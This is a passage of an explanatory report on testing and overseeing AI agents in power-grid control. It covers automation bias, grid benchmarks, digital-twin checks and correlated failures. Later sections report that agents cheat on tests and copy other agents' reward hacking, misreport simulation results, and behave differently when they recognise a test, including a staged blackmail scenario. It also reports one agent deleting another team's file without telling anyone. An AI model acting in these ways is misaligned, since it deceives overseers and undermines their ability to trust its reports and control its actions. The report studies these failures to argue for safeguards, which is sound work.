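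In March 2026, FERC modernised part of the rulebook by issuing a final rule on standards for virtualization, the use of software to run several separate computers on one machine (MRO, 2026). CIP-010-5 came out of the same drafting project. But the list of items in a baseline is only part of the difficulty with AI, because CIP-010 is meant to keep a system secure. A company can verify the source of a new model, scan it for malicious code and confirm that every firewall still works without learning whether the model gives worse advice than the old one.

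Brager, who writes for a consultancy that advises utilities, suggests a longer list of changes that should reopen a tool's approval, including changes to the model version, the tool's permissions, the data it can reach and the points at which a person must approve its actions. The last item is especially useful because removing an approval button might take only one line of configuration, but it turns an advisory tool into a control tool.

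### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating the supply of electricity. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, build in automatic logging and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company using it must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

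These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed December 2, 2027 as the new date.

The term "safety component" may exclude much of what a control room uses. The Act's explanatory text describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI model that detects dangerous overloads could fit that description, but one that handles dispatch, deciding how much each plant should produce, might not, because the grid can't function without dispatch. That would be odd, since a dispatch error could do more harm than a missed warning.

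The Act also lets suppliers of these systems assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the system first. In that respect it is weaker than NERC's procedure for remedial action schemes, but it is better suited to software that changes. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the supplier specified the change in advance and covered it in the first one. A supplier could therefore assess a planned range of updates together.

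### SAFERai.power

The US power industry is trying to develop a common way to assess AI tools before any regulator requires one. In 2026 the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) launched SAFERai.power. Its 28 founding members include NERC, PJM, MISO, large utilities such as Duke Energy and Southern Company, and the technology companies Microsoft and NVIDIA.

T&D World describes three planned products:

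- a risk framework that sets out how AI tools can fail, how much autonomy they have, what guardrails they need and how to rank different uses
- templates in which suppliers and utilities can document a system's risks
- an open-source toolkit for carrying out the assessments, with more scrutiny for some uses than others

The levels of autonomy could be the most useful part, because a forecast, a recommendation and an automatic order need different evidence. The templates might also solve the problem that neither a supplier nor a utility can assess the risk alone, since the supplier knows how it trained the model and the utility knows what the model can disconnect.

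The project's effect depends on whether companies choose to use the results, as was true of NERC's early standards. Its members include companies that sell AI, companies that want to buy it and the body that might later regulate it. This mix gives the framework a better chance of being practical, but the members share an interest in a test that their products can pass. A utility could decline to publish its assessment, and nothing in the plan would keep a tool out of a control room because of a poor result.

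### Is the operator's approval a real check?

NERC, PJM and the EU all rely on a person to catch an AI tool's mistakes. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, though mostly in aviation and medicine. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for other evidence.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students performed a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that announced events they needed to respond to, and others had only their instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65 percent of responses followed it, even though the instruments showed it was wrong.

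Experience reduces automation bias, but not enough to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
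|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group was more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist a wrong suggestion, but still answered wrongly more than half the time. Some of the drop may be due to harder scans rather than the suggestions.

Grid operators might do better than the students or the radiologists, because they work with colleagues, often have several minutes to decide and can run a simulation before they act. They might also do worse, because a useful tool would rarely be wrong, and an operator who saw no errors for months might stop looking for them. The students and radiologists saw many errors in a short session. The 2003 blackout is a warning, because FirstEnergy's operators kept trusting their alarm system for more than an hour after it went silent.

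Workload can turn approval into a formality even for a careful operator. If a tool makes a recommendation every five minutes, an operator on a 12-hour shift receives 144. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 4.8 hours, or 40 percent of the shift. An operator with other work to do will probably start approving the routine ones at a glance.

What the operator can check also matters. In PJM's load-shedding case, the method is useful because the problem has too many overloads and contingencies for the existing tools, so the operator can't reasonably be expected to solve it by hand and compare answers. The operator can instead run a separate simulation with the proposed customers disconnected and see whether the overloads disappear, which is easier than finding a plan. That would catch a plan that doesn't work, although it might miss one that cuts off 100 MW more than necessary.

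The separate simulation works as a check only if its data are accurate. If a line is out of service but both programs list it as working, both will give the same wrong answer, and the operator will be more confident in it than before.

The way a tool presents its advice can help too. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI suggestion, for example by making their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less. They would also take time in a control room, so they suit a decision about tomorrow's maintenance better than an overload that must be relieved in five minutes.

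A company could test its own operators in its training simulator by giving them mostly good recommendations with a few dangerous ones mixed in, then counting how many of the dangerous ones they reject. If they caught only three of ten, the company would have good reason not to count their approval as a safeguard against errors like the seven they missed. It should also record how often they reject good advice, because an operator who refuses everything would catch every error but make the tool useless.

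## How can an AI agent's reliability on grid tasks be tested?

Operators will miss some of an AI tool's mistakes, so a utility also needs to know how often the tool makes them. In 2026, researchers published several tests of AI agents on power-system work, but none let an agent operate a live grid. Most measure how well an agent analyses a simulated network, which is only part of what it would do in a control room.

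### Exam questions

No language model appears to have a published score on NERC's system operator exam. The nearest substitute is a set of power-industry questions from EPRI, the institute that launched SAFERai.power. Behr reported in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (2025) that GPT-5 did best on the difficult open-ended questions in late 2025. The American Public Power Association quoted EPRI's warning that accuracy on open-ended questions could fall below 50 percent in some cases.

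Models have improved since then, but EPRI's *The Power Sector’s AI Benchmarking Hub*, a website updated as EPRI tests new models, still shows lower accuracy on expert-level questions. Models also do worse when they write short answers than when they choose from a list. NERC's exam is multiple-choice, so a model's score on it would probably overstate how well the model could advise an operator, who doesn't supply a list of possible answers.

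Reactor operators in the United States must score at least 80 percent on a written exam. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) treats a model's score of 80 percent or higher as support for using the model alongside a licensed operator, not in place of one.

### Finding the worst pairs of failures

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a job that planning engineers do. The test network had 46 lines and transformers, which makes 1,035 possible pairs of failures. An agent could simulate only 80 pairs and had to list the 20 that would cause the worst overloads. The limit recreates a constraint of large networks, where 10,000 lines make about 50 million pairs, too many to simulate.

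A hidden program simulated all 1,035 pairs and gave an agent credit only for pairs that the agent had both simulated and submitted. This scoring penalises guesses, because an engineer should not call a network safe without a calculation to support it. The table gives the average results over eight versions of the network.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule: simulate pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
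| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 did best of the four language models but much worse than a simple rule, and its results varied widely between versions of the network, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Command-R found 13 percent of the worst pairs but usually failed to submit its list.

The agents could also change the power plants' outputs to reduce the overloads, but none of the language models tried, so their scores measure only how well they find problems. The simulation also left out voltage, so it could not have revealed a voltage collapse.

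A control-room agent would also have to combine readings from many devices. *PowerBench* (2026), which uses synthetic data, found that leading models did reasonably well on tasks involving one device but struggled with tasks involving several. In many of the failures, the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so more data would not have helped.

### Repairing a model and ranking faults

*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on dynamic studies, which simulate the seconds after a disturbance. In the first task, a computer model of a solar plant had four control settings that were far too high, and it failed all eight quality tests. The agent could change only those settings and had five attempts. Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, repaired the model in all ten of their runs, usually on the first attempt. The smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded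 in nine.

This would save an engineer time, but repairing the model does not change the plant. If the real inverters still have the old settings, the agent has replaced a model that correctly predicted trouble with one that fails to predict it. Someone has to compare the new settings with the plant's, as in the verification step of an interconnection study.

The second task involved ten possible short circuits. The agent used records of earlier simulations to estimate how severe each would be, simulated the three worst, and tested equipment that might stabilise the network. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the task correctly in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, never succeeded. Haiku and Qwen failed mainly because they had trouble operating the simulation software, not because they misjudged the faults.

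The median run took about 6 to 12 minutes, depending on the model. That is fast enough to prepare for the next day's conditions, but the 2011 cascade that blacked out San Diego took less than 11 minutes.

### Grid Studio's 519 tasks

*An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, by Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), reports the highest scores. They work for Grid Agents, which makes an agent called Grid Studio, and they ran the evaluation themselves. The 519 tasks came from eight published benchmarks and covered networks of 4 to 9,241 buses.

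For half of the score, the agent needed both a correct answer and records proving that it had run the required study on the correct version of the network. The other half rewarded accurate answers, with partial credit for numbers that came close.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Grid Studio | 99.9% |
| Codex CLI, a general coding agent using GPT-6.1 sol | 99.4% |
| Power-Agent, a coding agent with added power-system tools | 99.4% |
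| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 85.4% |
| GPT-6.1 sol without tools | 40.8% |

Grid Studio leads two of its rivals by only half a percentage point, so its makers' interest in the result matters less than it might seem. More importantly, GPT-6.1 sol scored 41 percent in the system where it had to work from a text description of the network and 99 percent in the one where it could write and run code. Language models are unreliable at solving large sets of equations but good at using other software to solve them.

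These scores do not replace the weaker ones on finding pairs of failures, because the collection's 15 tasks from *PowerAgentBench-SS* involve single failures. Only seven of the 519 tasks involve choosing which equipment to switch after a double failure, and these are probably the closest to an operator's decisions. Each task is also a single study with a known answer, whereas an operator has to work out which study to run, using measurements that may be wrong, while the grid keeps changing.

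### The model proposes and the solver computes

In most grid agents, therefore, the language model interprets the request and chooses a study, an established solver does the calculation, and the model explains the result. *GridMind* (2025) describes an early example, whose standing instructions barred the model from making up a solver's output. Etingov and Biswas (2026), in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, restricted their agents more firmly by letting them operate a commercial grid simulator only through 21 approved functions. The agents completed the sample studies, which shows that the method can work, but Etingov and Biswas did not repeat the runs systematically enough to measure how often it fails.

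An AI agent can run a grid simulation correctly and still misreport the result. In *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026), agents added a 100 MW customer to a simulated 10,000-bus network and then simulated a short circuit. Across 120 sessions, which also included simpler fault studies, every command was right and every simulation matched a human's. But in two sessions the agent's report took the starting voltage from the wrong bus, implying that the new customer had lowered the local voltage by 2.6 percent of the normal level when the true drop was 15.9 percent. A program that checked whether each number came from the solver would have missed the error, because both voltages in the comparison did.

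An agent that acts on the grid also needs a separate program to predict the physical effect of each order before it goes out, and to block the order if the result would break a limit. Engineers often call the program's copy of the grid a digital twin. The program checks the order itself, so the result doesn't depend on how convincingly the agent explains the order.

### Checking one proposed action

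Suppose an agent must reduce costs for the imaginary city with three 400 MW import lines. It proposes shutting down the local plant and importing all 900 MW.

The program first checks the form of the order. The plant exists, and zero is an allowed output, so the order passes.

Next, the program makes the change in its copy of the grid and calculates the flows. In the simplest method, called DC power flow, the flow on a line is

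flow = b × (θ₁ − θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the voltage waves at the two ends, and b measures how readily the line carries power. Suppose b is 3,000 MW per radian for each line. Three lines then need an angle difference of 0.1 radians to deliver 900 MW, and each carries 300 MW. The order passes again.

The program then removes one line and repeats the calculation. The two remaining lines need an angle difference of 0.15 radians to deliver 900 MW, so each carries 450 MW, which is 50 MW over its limit. The program blocks the order, records the reason and alerts an operator. An order that left the plant on and kept imports at 800 MW would pass.

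DC power flow ignores voltage and reactive power. A fuller check would add both, and would simulate the first seconds after the line failed.

### How often do the checks stop bad actions?

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) used a simulated 14-bus network to test a check that blocks any action that would split the network, overload a line or generator, or disconnect too many customers. The proposed actions came from a random source, not a language model. In 500 of the 1,000 trials, Rafy set the source to produce an unsafe action 84 percent of the time, and it produced 421 unsafe actions. The check stopped all of them and blocked no safe actions. A simpler check of the actions' form let all 421 through.

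The perfect score was close to guaranteed, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe and to check them. In a more informative second experiment, Rafy changed the simulated grid but not the check's model, so the two no longer matched. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the check approved.

| Size of the error | Model has the wrong demand | Model overstates the lines' limits |
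|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The errors in demand were random and partly cancelled out, but the errors in line limits all made the grid look stronger than it was. In the city's case, if each line could really carry only 320 MW, the program would still approve 800 MW of imports. After one failure, each remaining line would carry 400 MW, 25 percent above its true limit.

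Rafy's check also did not simulate further failures, so it would have stopped with each line carrying 300 MW and allowed the full 900 MW import.

A check is even less useful when it shares the agent's false information. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured this on a simulated local network with 26 solar installations. Xia tested 1,654 requests to let some of the installations produce more power, which raises the voltage. A request was unsafe if it would leave any voltage outside 95 to 105 percent of normal, and all the requests were close to the limit. Xia kept the simulated "true" grid separate from the operator's model of it.

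The ordinary check approved 3 percent of unsafe requests when it had accurate data and 95 percent when it had false data about the solar installations' output and voltage.

Xia's alternative used readings from up to four customers' meters, which reached the operator by a separate route. It added the predicted voltage rise to each reading and rejected the request if the total was too high. It then carried out a quarter or half of the request to check whether the voltage changed as predicted. These checks reduced the approval rate for unsafe requests from 95 to 3.1 percent.

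The check's main drawback was that it rejected 22 percent of safe requests when the data were accurate. That figure would be lower in ordinary use, because every safe request in the test was within 1 percent of the limit. When the false data were tailored to the check, it approved 20 percent of unsafe requests, so independent readings reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Honest mistakes in a utility's records were harder to catch. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the three phases, the ordinary check approved 42 percent of unsafe requests and the new one approved 12 percent. The meters helped less here because the utility used the same records to identify which phase each meter was on.

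Xia also tested three Claude models as the agent. They read the meters without being told to in at least 89 percent of runs, and none of the 174 unsafe requests they received with false data led to a violation. Misleading text in the data later led two of the models to approve a few unsafe requests, but an enforced check stopped them.

In a further experiment, two of the models could choose to use the new check as a tool, and did so in at least 93 percent of runs. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones came from requests that the check had wrongly approved. A compulsory check is still worthwhile for an agent that might skip it, but it won't prevent violations that the check misses.

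### How many trials does a reliability claim need?

Suppose an agent has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. If the agent fails once during the test, the numbers rise to about 4,700 and 47,000.

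Even the stricter claim may not be enough for an agent that acts often. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. At one failure per ten thousand decisions, it would still make about ten mistakes a year. The checks and the N-1 rule would have to contain them.

The table applies the same reasoning to the published results, as if all their trials had been independent.

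| Test | Trials | Failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 repairing a solar plant's model (Zhang and colleagues) | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Agents issuing simulation commands (Tsybina and colleagues) | 120 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Claude models facing unsafe requests with false data (Xia) | 174 | 0 | 1.7% |
| Grid Studio's strict test (Huang and colleagues) | 519 | 3 | 1.5% |

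None of these tests comes close to supporting a claim of one failure in a thousand.

### Why similar trials count for less

The trials were not independent either. Tsybina and colleagues' 120 sessions were repeats of three experiments. Xia's 174 unsafe requests came from testing three models in the same 29 situations, with two kinds of false data in each. If the situation alone determined whether an agent failed, the 174 requests would count as only 29 trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 10 percent.

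A common approximation from survey statistics estimates how many independent trials a set of similar ones is worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per situation, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. Suppose a company runs 3,000 trials, using 30 small variations of each of 100 situations. If ρ is 0.5, those trials provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. A perfect score would then support a failure rate below about 1.5 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent trials would support.

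If one decision in a thousand is made during an emergency, a test of 30,000 typical decisions will include only about 30 emergency decisions. An agent could fail on a tenth of those and still meet an overall target of one failure in ten thousand. Testers should therefore set a separate target for emergencies and test enough emergency decisions to show whether the agent meets it.

### What simulators can add

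Simulators make this possible because testers can create as many emergencies as they like. Xia's 1,500 main runs with Claude models cost $61, so 30,000 would cost roughly $1,200 at the same average price. It is harder to write thousands of situations that differ in ways that matter, such as which lines are missing, which instruments have failed, which records are outdated and which telephone calls are misunderstood.

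Faster approximate models can help find difficult cases. NLR's *generative artificial intelligence for the power grid* describes models that learn from detailed simulations and can then screen far more scenarios, though validation still includes detailed simulation and human review. A tester could use the fast model to find conditions close to a limit, then run the agent in a detailed simulation of those conditions to judge its actions.

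The tests should also include conditions outside the agent's operating envelope, where the right response is to stop and call an operator. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) treats detecting such conditions as part of reliability. The survey covers power systems, vehicles, computing and communication networks, and finds no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness in any of them.

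Running more trials does not correct the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated solar plants ride through every fault, as the models of the plants near Odessa did, an agent can pass all 30,000 trials without ever facing the loss of 1,700 MW of solar power. An agent might also behave differently if it recognised that it was in a test.

### Running on live data without control

Utilities can address some of these problems by giving an agent live data but no permission to send orders. The agent records what it would have done while the operators run the grid as usual. It has to deal with real measurements, including late and faulty ones, but its mistakes can't affect equipment unless an operator acts on its advice.

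EPRI's aLLarMa application, which EPRI (2026) presented to its members, answers questions about real-time grid data and alarms. EPRI also plans trials in which member utilities use AI assistants in their daily work, to measure accuracy, trust and the effect on operations. The EPRI Journal advises utilities to begin where errors are easy to detect and do little harm.

Live trials are slow to produce independent evidence. An agent that makes one recommendation every five minutes would make 30,000 in 104 days, but most would be nearly identical to the one before. If each day counted as a single independent trial, 30,000 trials would take 82 years. Live trials are therefore better for finding what is missing from the simulator than for proving a very low failure rate.

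It also can't show directly what would have happened if the operator had followed the agent's advice. Suppose the agent recommends 900 MW of imports for the imaginary city, the operator safely keeps them at 800 MW, and no line fails that day. The agent's choice would also have avoided an outage, even though it was unsafe. An engineer has to run that choice through a simulation, preferably with later, corrected measurements, and count it as a failure if it would have broken the N-1 rule.

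Advisory trials also leave out the effects of the agent's own actions. If it cut a plant's output at noon, it would have to deal with the changed grid at 12:05. A utility could test this in a simulator first, then let the agent control something small, such as one battery, within limits that the N-1 rule already covers.

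## Do the grid's assumptions about failure hold for AI agents?

Tests can show how often an AI agent makes mistakes, but grid approvals also depend on assumptions about what those mistakes will be like. Reviewers assume that:

- engineers can list a control's triggers and actions in advance
- failures are mostly single and independent
- equipment behaves in service as it did in tests
- everyone can check a proposal against a shared, validated model of the system.

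*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that power grids already follow the logic that autonomous AI needs. This argument is persuasive only if the grid's assumptions about failure, or good substitutes for them, also hold for AI agents.

### Can anyone list what an agent will do?

The remedial action scheme at the imaginary 900 MW plant follows one rule, which is to trip one unit if either line opens while output is above 600 MW. A reviewer can simulate that action and the effects of a misfire.

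A general-purpose agent has no such rule. If an agent can choose among 20 commands at each of ten steps, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences. Nobody could simulate them all, and a small change in the wording of a request might lead the agent to choose a different sequence.

The best reply is that a reviewer does not need to list the sequences if engineers confine the agent to an operating envelope. Suppose the imaginary city with three import lines needs 900 MW, and the agent can only set the local plant's output between 0 and 100 MW. The reviewer can study the worst thing the agent could do, whatever its reasons, which is to shut the plant down. That would break the N-1 rule and, if the plant takes four hours to restart, leave the city exposed for that long. The reviewer would therefore forbid shutdowns on days when demand might exceed 800 MW.

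The envelope has to be built into the agent's permissions or enforced by a separate program, because agents don't reliably follow instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 AI models on cybersecurity tasks after telling them not to cheat. The strictest wording reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when told not to.

Confining the agent makes it much less useful. If one import line fails, the city must find 500 MW locally or disconnect customers. An agent that controls only a 100 MW plant would have to hand the problem to an operator when speed matters most. Engineers could let the agent disconnect customers too, but then the worst it could do is black out the city. Much of a general agent's appeal is that it can handle situations nobody listed in advance, and tight limits remove most of that ability.

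The first assumption is false for a general agent, but grid approvals can work without it. Market dispatch already produces combinations of plant outputs that nobody listed. A reviewer can approve an agent if the grid can tolerate the worst action the agent is permitted to take. In practice, this limits agents to fairly small jobs.

### Do agents fail one at a time?

The N-1 rule and the tests for remedial action schemes both deal with single failures. Engineers have long known that components can share a flaw, and they measure this danger with the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures whose cause disables the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the beta factor as the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems.

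If each of two components fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The two components therefore fail together about once in 10,000 times, about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

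| β | Chance that both fail | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Same |
| 0.005 | 1 in 167,000 | 6 times |
| 0.05 | 1 in 19,600 | 51 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |
| 0.46 | 1 in 2,200 | 460 times |

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, report that IEC 61508 expects a β of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems of different designs. For a panel of nine AI models from seven families, they calculate a β of about 0.46. They call this figure indicative because the models were judging text rather than auditing. The calculation also assumes each model misses a tenth of the faults, and β could differ for rarer failures.

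*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks in which at least one failed. The link between their failures weakened when the second agent used a different model, which suggests that the handover alone did not cause it. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

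Better models do not solve the problem of models making the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more errors they had in common.

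This weakens the case for voting, which NERC accepts as protection against misfires. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), three models extracted hazard warnings from web pages about chemicals. The vote was wrong once in 90 attempts, and the best model was never wrong.

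One manufacturer's inverters accounted for nearly two thirds of the solar power the grid lost in the second Odessa event. AI agents could fail together on a larger scale, because many companies may use the same model.

Sharing a model makes agents more likely to fail together, though it does not change the average number of failures. Suppose 50 control rooms each use an agent that fails once in 1,000 decisions. If the agents fail independently, which is the pattern the N-1 rule is designed for, at least one will fail in about 5 percent of rounds of decisions, and it will nearly always be the only one. If they always fail together, they will fail in only 0.1 percent of rounds, but each failure will affect all 50 control rooms.

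Failures can also spread from one agent to another, much as outages cascade through a grid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheated to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it, and 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

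Diversity is the obvious remedy for shared failure, and some evidence supports it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared pairs of models by the patterns in their writing. The most different pairs scored about half as high on a measure of shared failure as the most similar ones. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that people and AI fail in different ways, so even an imperfect AI system can be a useful check on a person.

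Radpour's argument is strongest when the person does the work and the AI system checks it. If the AI system acts first, the person may follow it, as many radiologists did. A conventional power-flow program is a better check on an agent because it shares no training data with the agent, although both may receive the same false measurements.

Independent failure is therefore a bad assumption for agents that use the same model, and a doubtful one for agents that use different models. A planner should treat all the agents running one model as a single element that could fail all at once. If those agents can shut down ten 300 MW plants, the contingency is 3,000 MW, which is more than the largest sudden loss Texas prepares for.

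### Does a test predict behaviour in service?

A relay that trips at 600 amperes on a test bench should do the same in a substation. An AI agent is less predictable, because it may cheat to pass a test or behave differently when it recognises one.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results on how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Below are some of the rates from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, averaged over 25 scenarios.

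| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent on the grid could similarly relieve an overloaded line by disconnecting a plant that a neighbouring utility needed.

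The differences between models are encouraging, since a utility could choose one that seldom cheats. But at a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that acts every five minutes would cheat about 840 times a year. The rate on the grid could be much lower or higher, and we can't tell which from Gray Swan's scenarios.

Emergencies may be especially risky because some have no good solution. An operator may ask an agent to keep every customer connected and every line within its limits when doing both is impossible. The US standards institute NIST describes an experiment in which researchers made benchmark tasks impossible, and some leading models cheated on most of them.

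Cheating also makes test scores less useful. In Kouremetis's experiment, models with no instruction against cheating passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, or 26.1 percent excluding passes that involved cheating. An examiner who looked only at the final answers would have overestimated what the models could do.

Asking a model whether it did something wrong is not a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The five models tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

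Some models also recognise tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's safety, says that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 percent of automated test conversations. Earlier that year, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail someone. The model did so in 55 percent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of runs where it stated that it was in a test. Both models are now old, and a model's statements may not match what drives its behaviour, but a gap that large is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests.

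Suppose an agent recognises four out of five tests as tests and never fails those, but fails 5 percent of the time otherwise. It would fail 1 percent of the time in testing and 5 percent of the time in service. Running more tests would make the 1 percent estimate more precise but no closer to the failure rate in service.

The best reply is that grid equipment also behaves unexpectedly in service, so owners must record and analyse what their automatic schemes do. AI agents can be monitored in the same way. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluator METR, includes 25 incidents in which agents both exceeded their authority and deceived someone. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

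Monitoring is a good way to handle mistakes that people can reverse. It helps less with an order that starts a cascade, because operators may find the evidence only after the blackout.

Records of how AI agents perform in service are also much worse than the grid's. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving and rates 3.4 percent of them as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate like the one NERC publishes for protection systems.

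Of the grid's assumptions about failure, this one fits AI agents least. A good test result can justify giving an agent a small job under close observation, but it is weak evidence about how the agent would handle a rare emergency with real consequences.

### Who has a model of the whole system?

A utility, its neighbour and its regulator can enter the same data on lines, plants and demand into a power-flow program and get the same answer. The data may be wrong, as they were in the 2011 blackout, but everyone agrees on the equations and can compare the results with measurements. In other industries, reviewers can calculate only some of the effects of an agent's actions.

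| Field | What a reviewer can calculate | What is much harder to predict | Who has a wide view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | A firm's losses if prices fall by a given amount | How other traders will react | Exchanges, clearing houses and regulators each see part of the market |
| Logistics | Stock, capacity and deliveries within one company | How suppliers and competitors will react | Usually nobody outside each company's own network |
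| Medicine | Demand for beds and staff | How a particular patient will respond to treatment | Each hospital sees its own patients, and regulators mostly learn of harm afterwards |

An example from logistics shows why a good model of one company is not enough. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week and keeps two weeks' sales in stock. When sales rise to 110, it orders 130 units, 110 to replace what it sold and 20 to add to its stock. Its wholesaler follows the same rule, so it orders 190 from the factory, 130 to replace what it sold and 60 to add to its stock. A 10 percent rise in the shop's sales therefore causes a 90 percent rise in the factory's orders. Two AI agents could cause the same problem even if each followed a sensible rule perfectly.

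In finance, a limit can partly replace a model of what traders will do. For most of the trading day, US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. But a stock market can close for 15 minutes with limited harm, whereas a grid or an emergency department cannot.

Hospitals have good models for some jobs and poor ones for others. In the simplest queue model, the average number of patients waiting or being treated is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the staff are busy, so it rises from 4 when u is 80 percent to 19 when u is 95 percent. A reviewer could use a more detailed version to test an agent that assigns beds, but no comparable formula can show whether a particular patient with chest pain can safely go home. Dai and colleagues would automate low-risk hospital work and leave high-risk decisions to people, and they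 consider a second AI model a weak safeguard.

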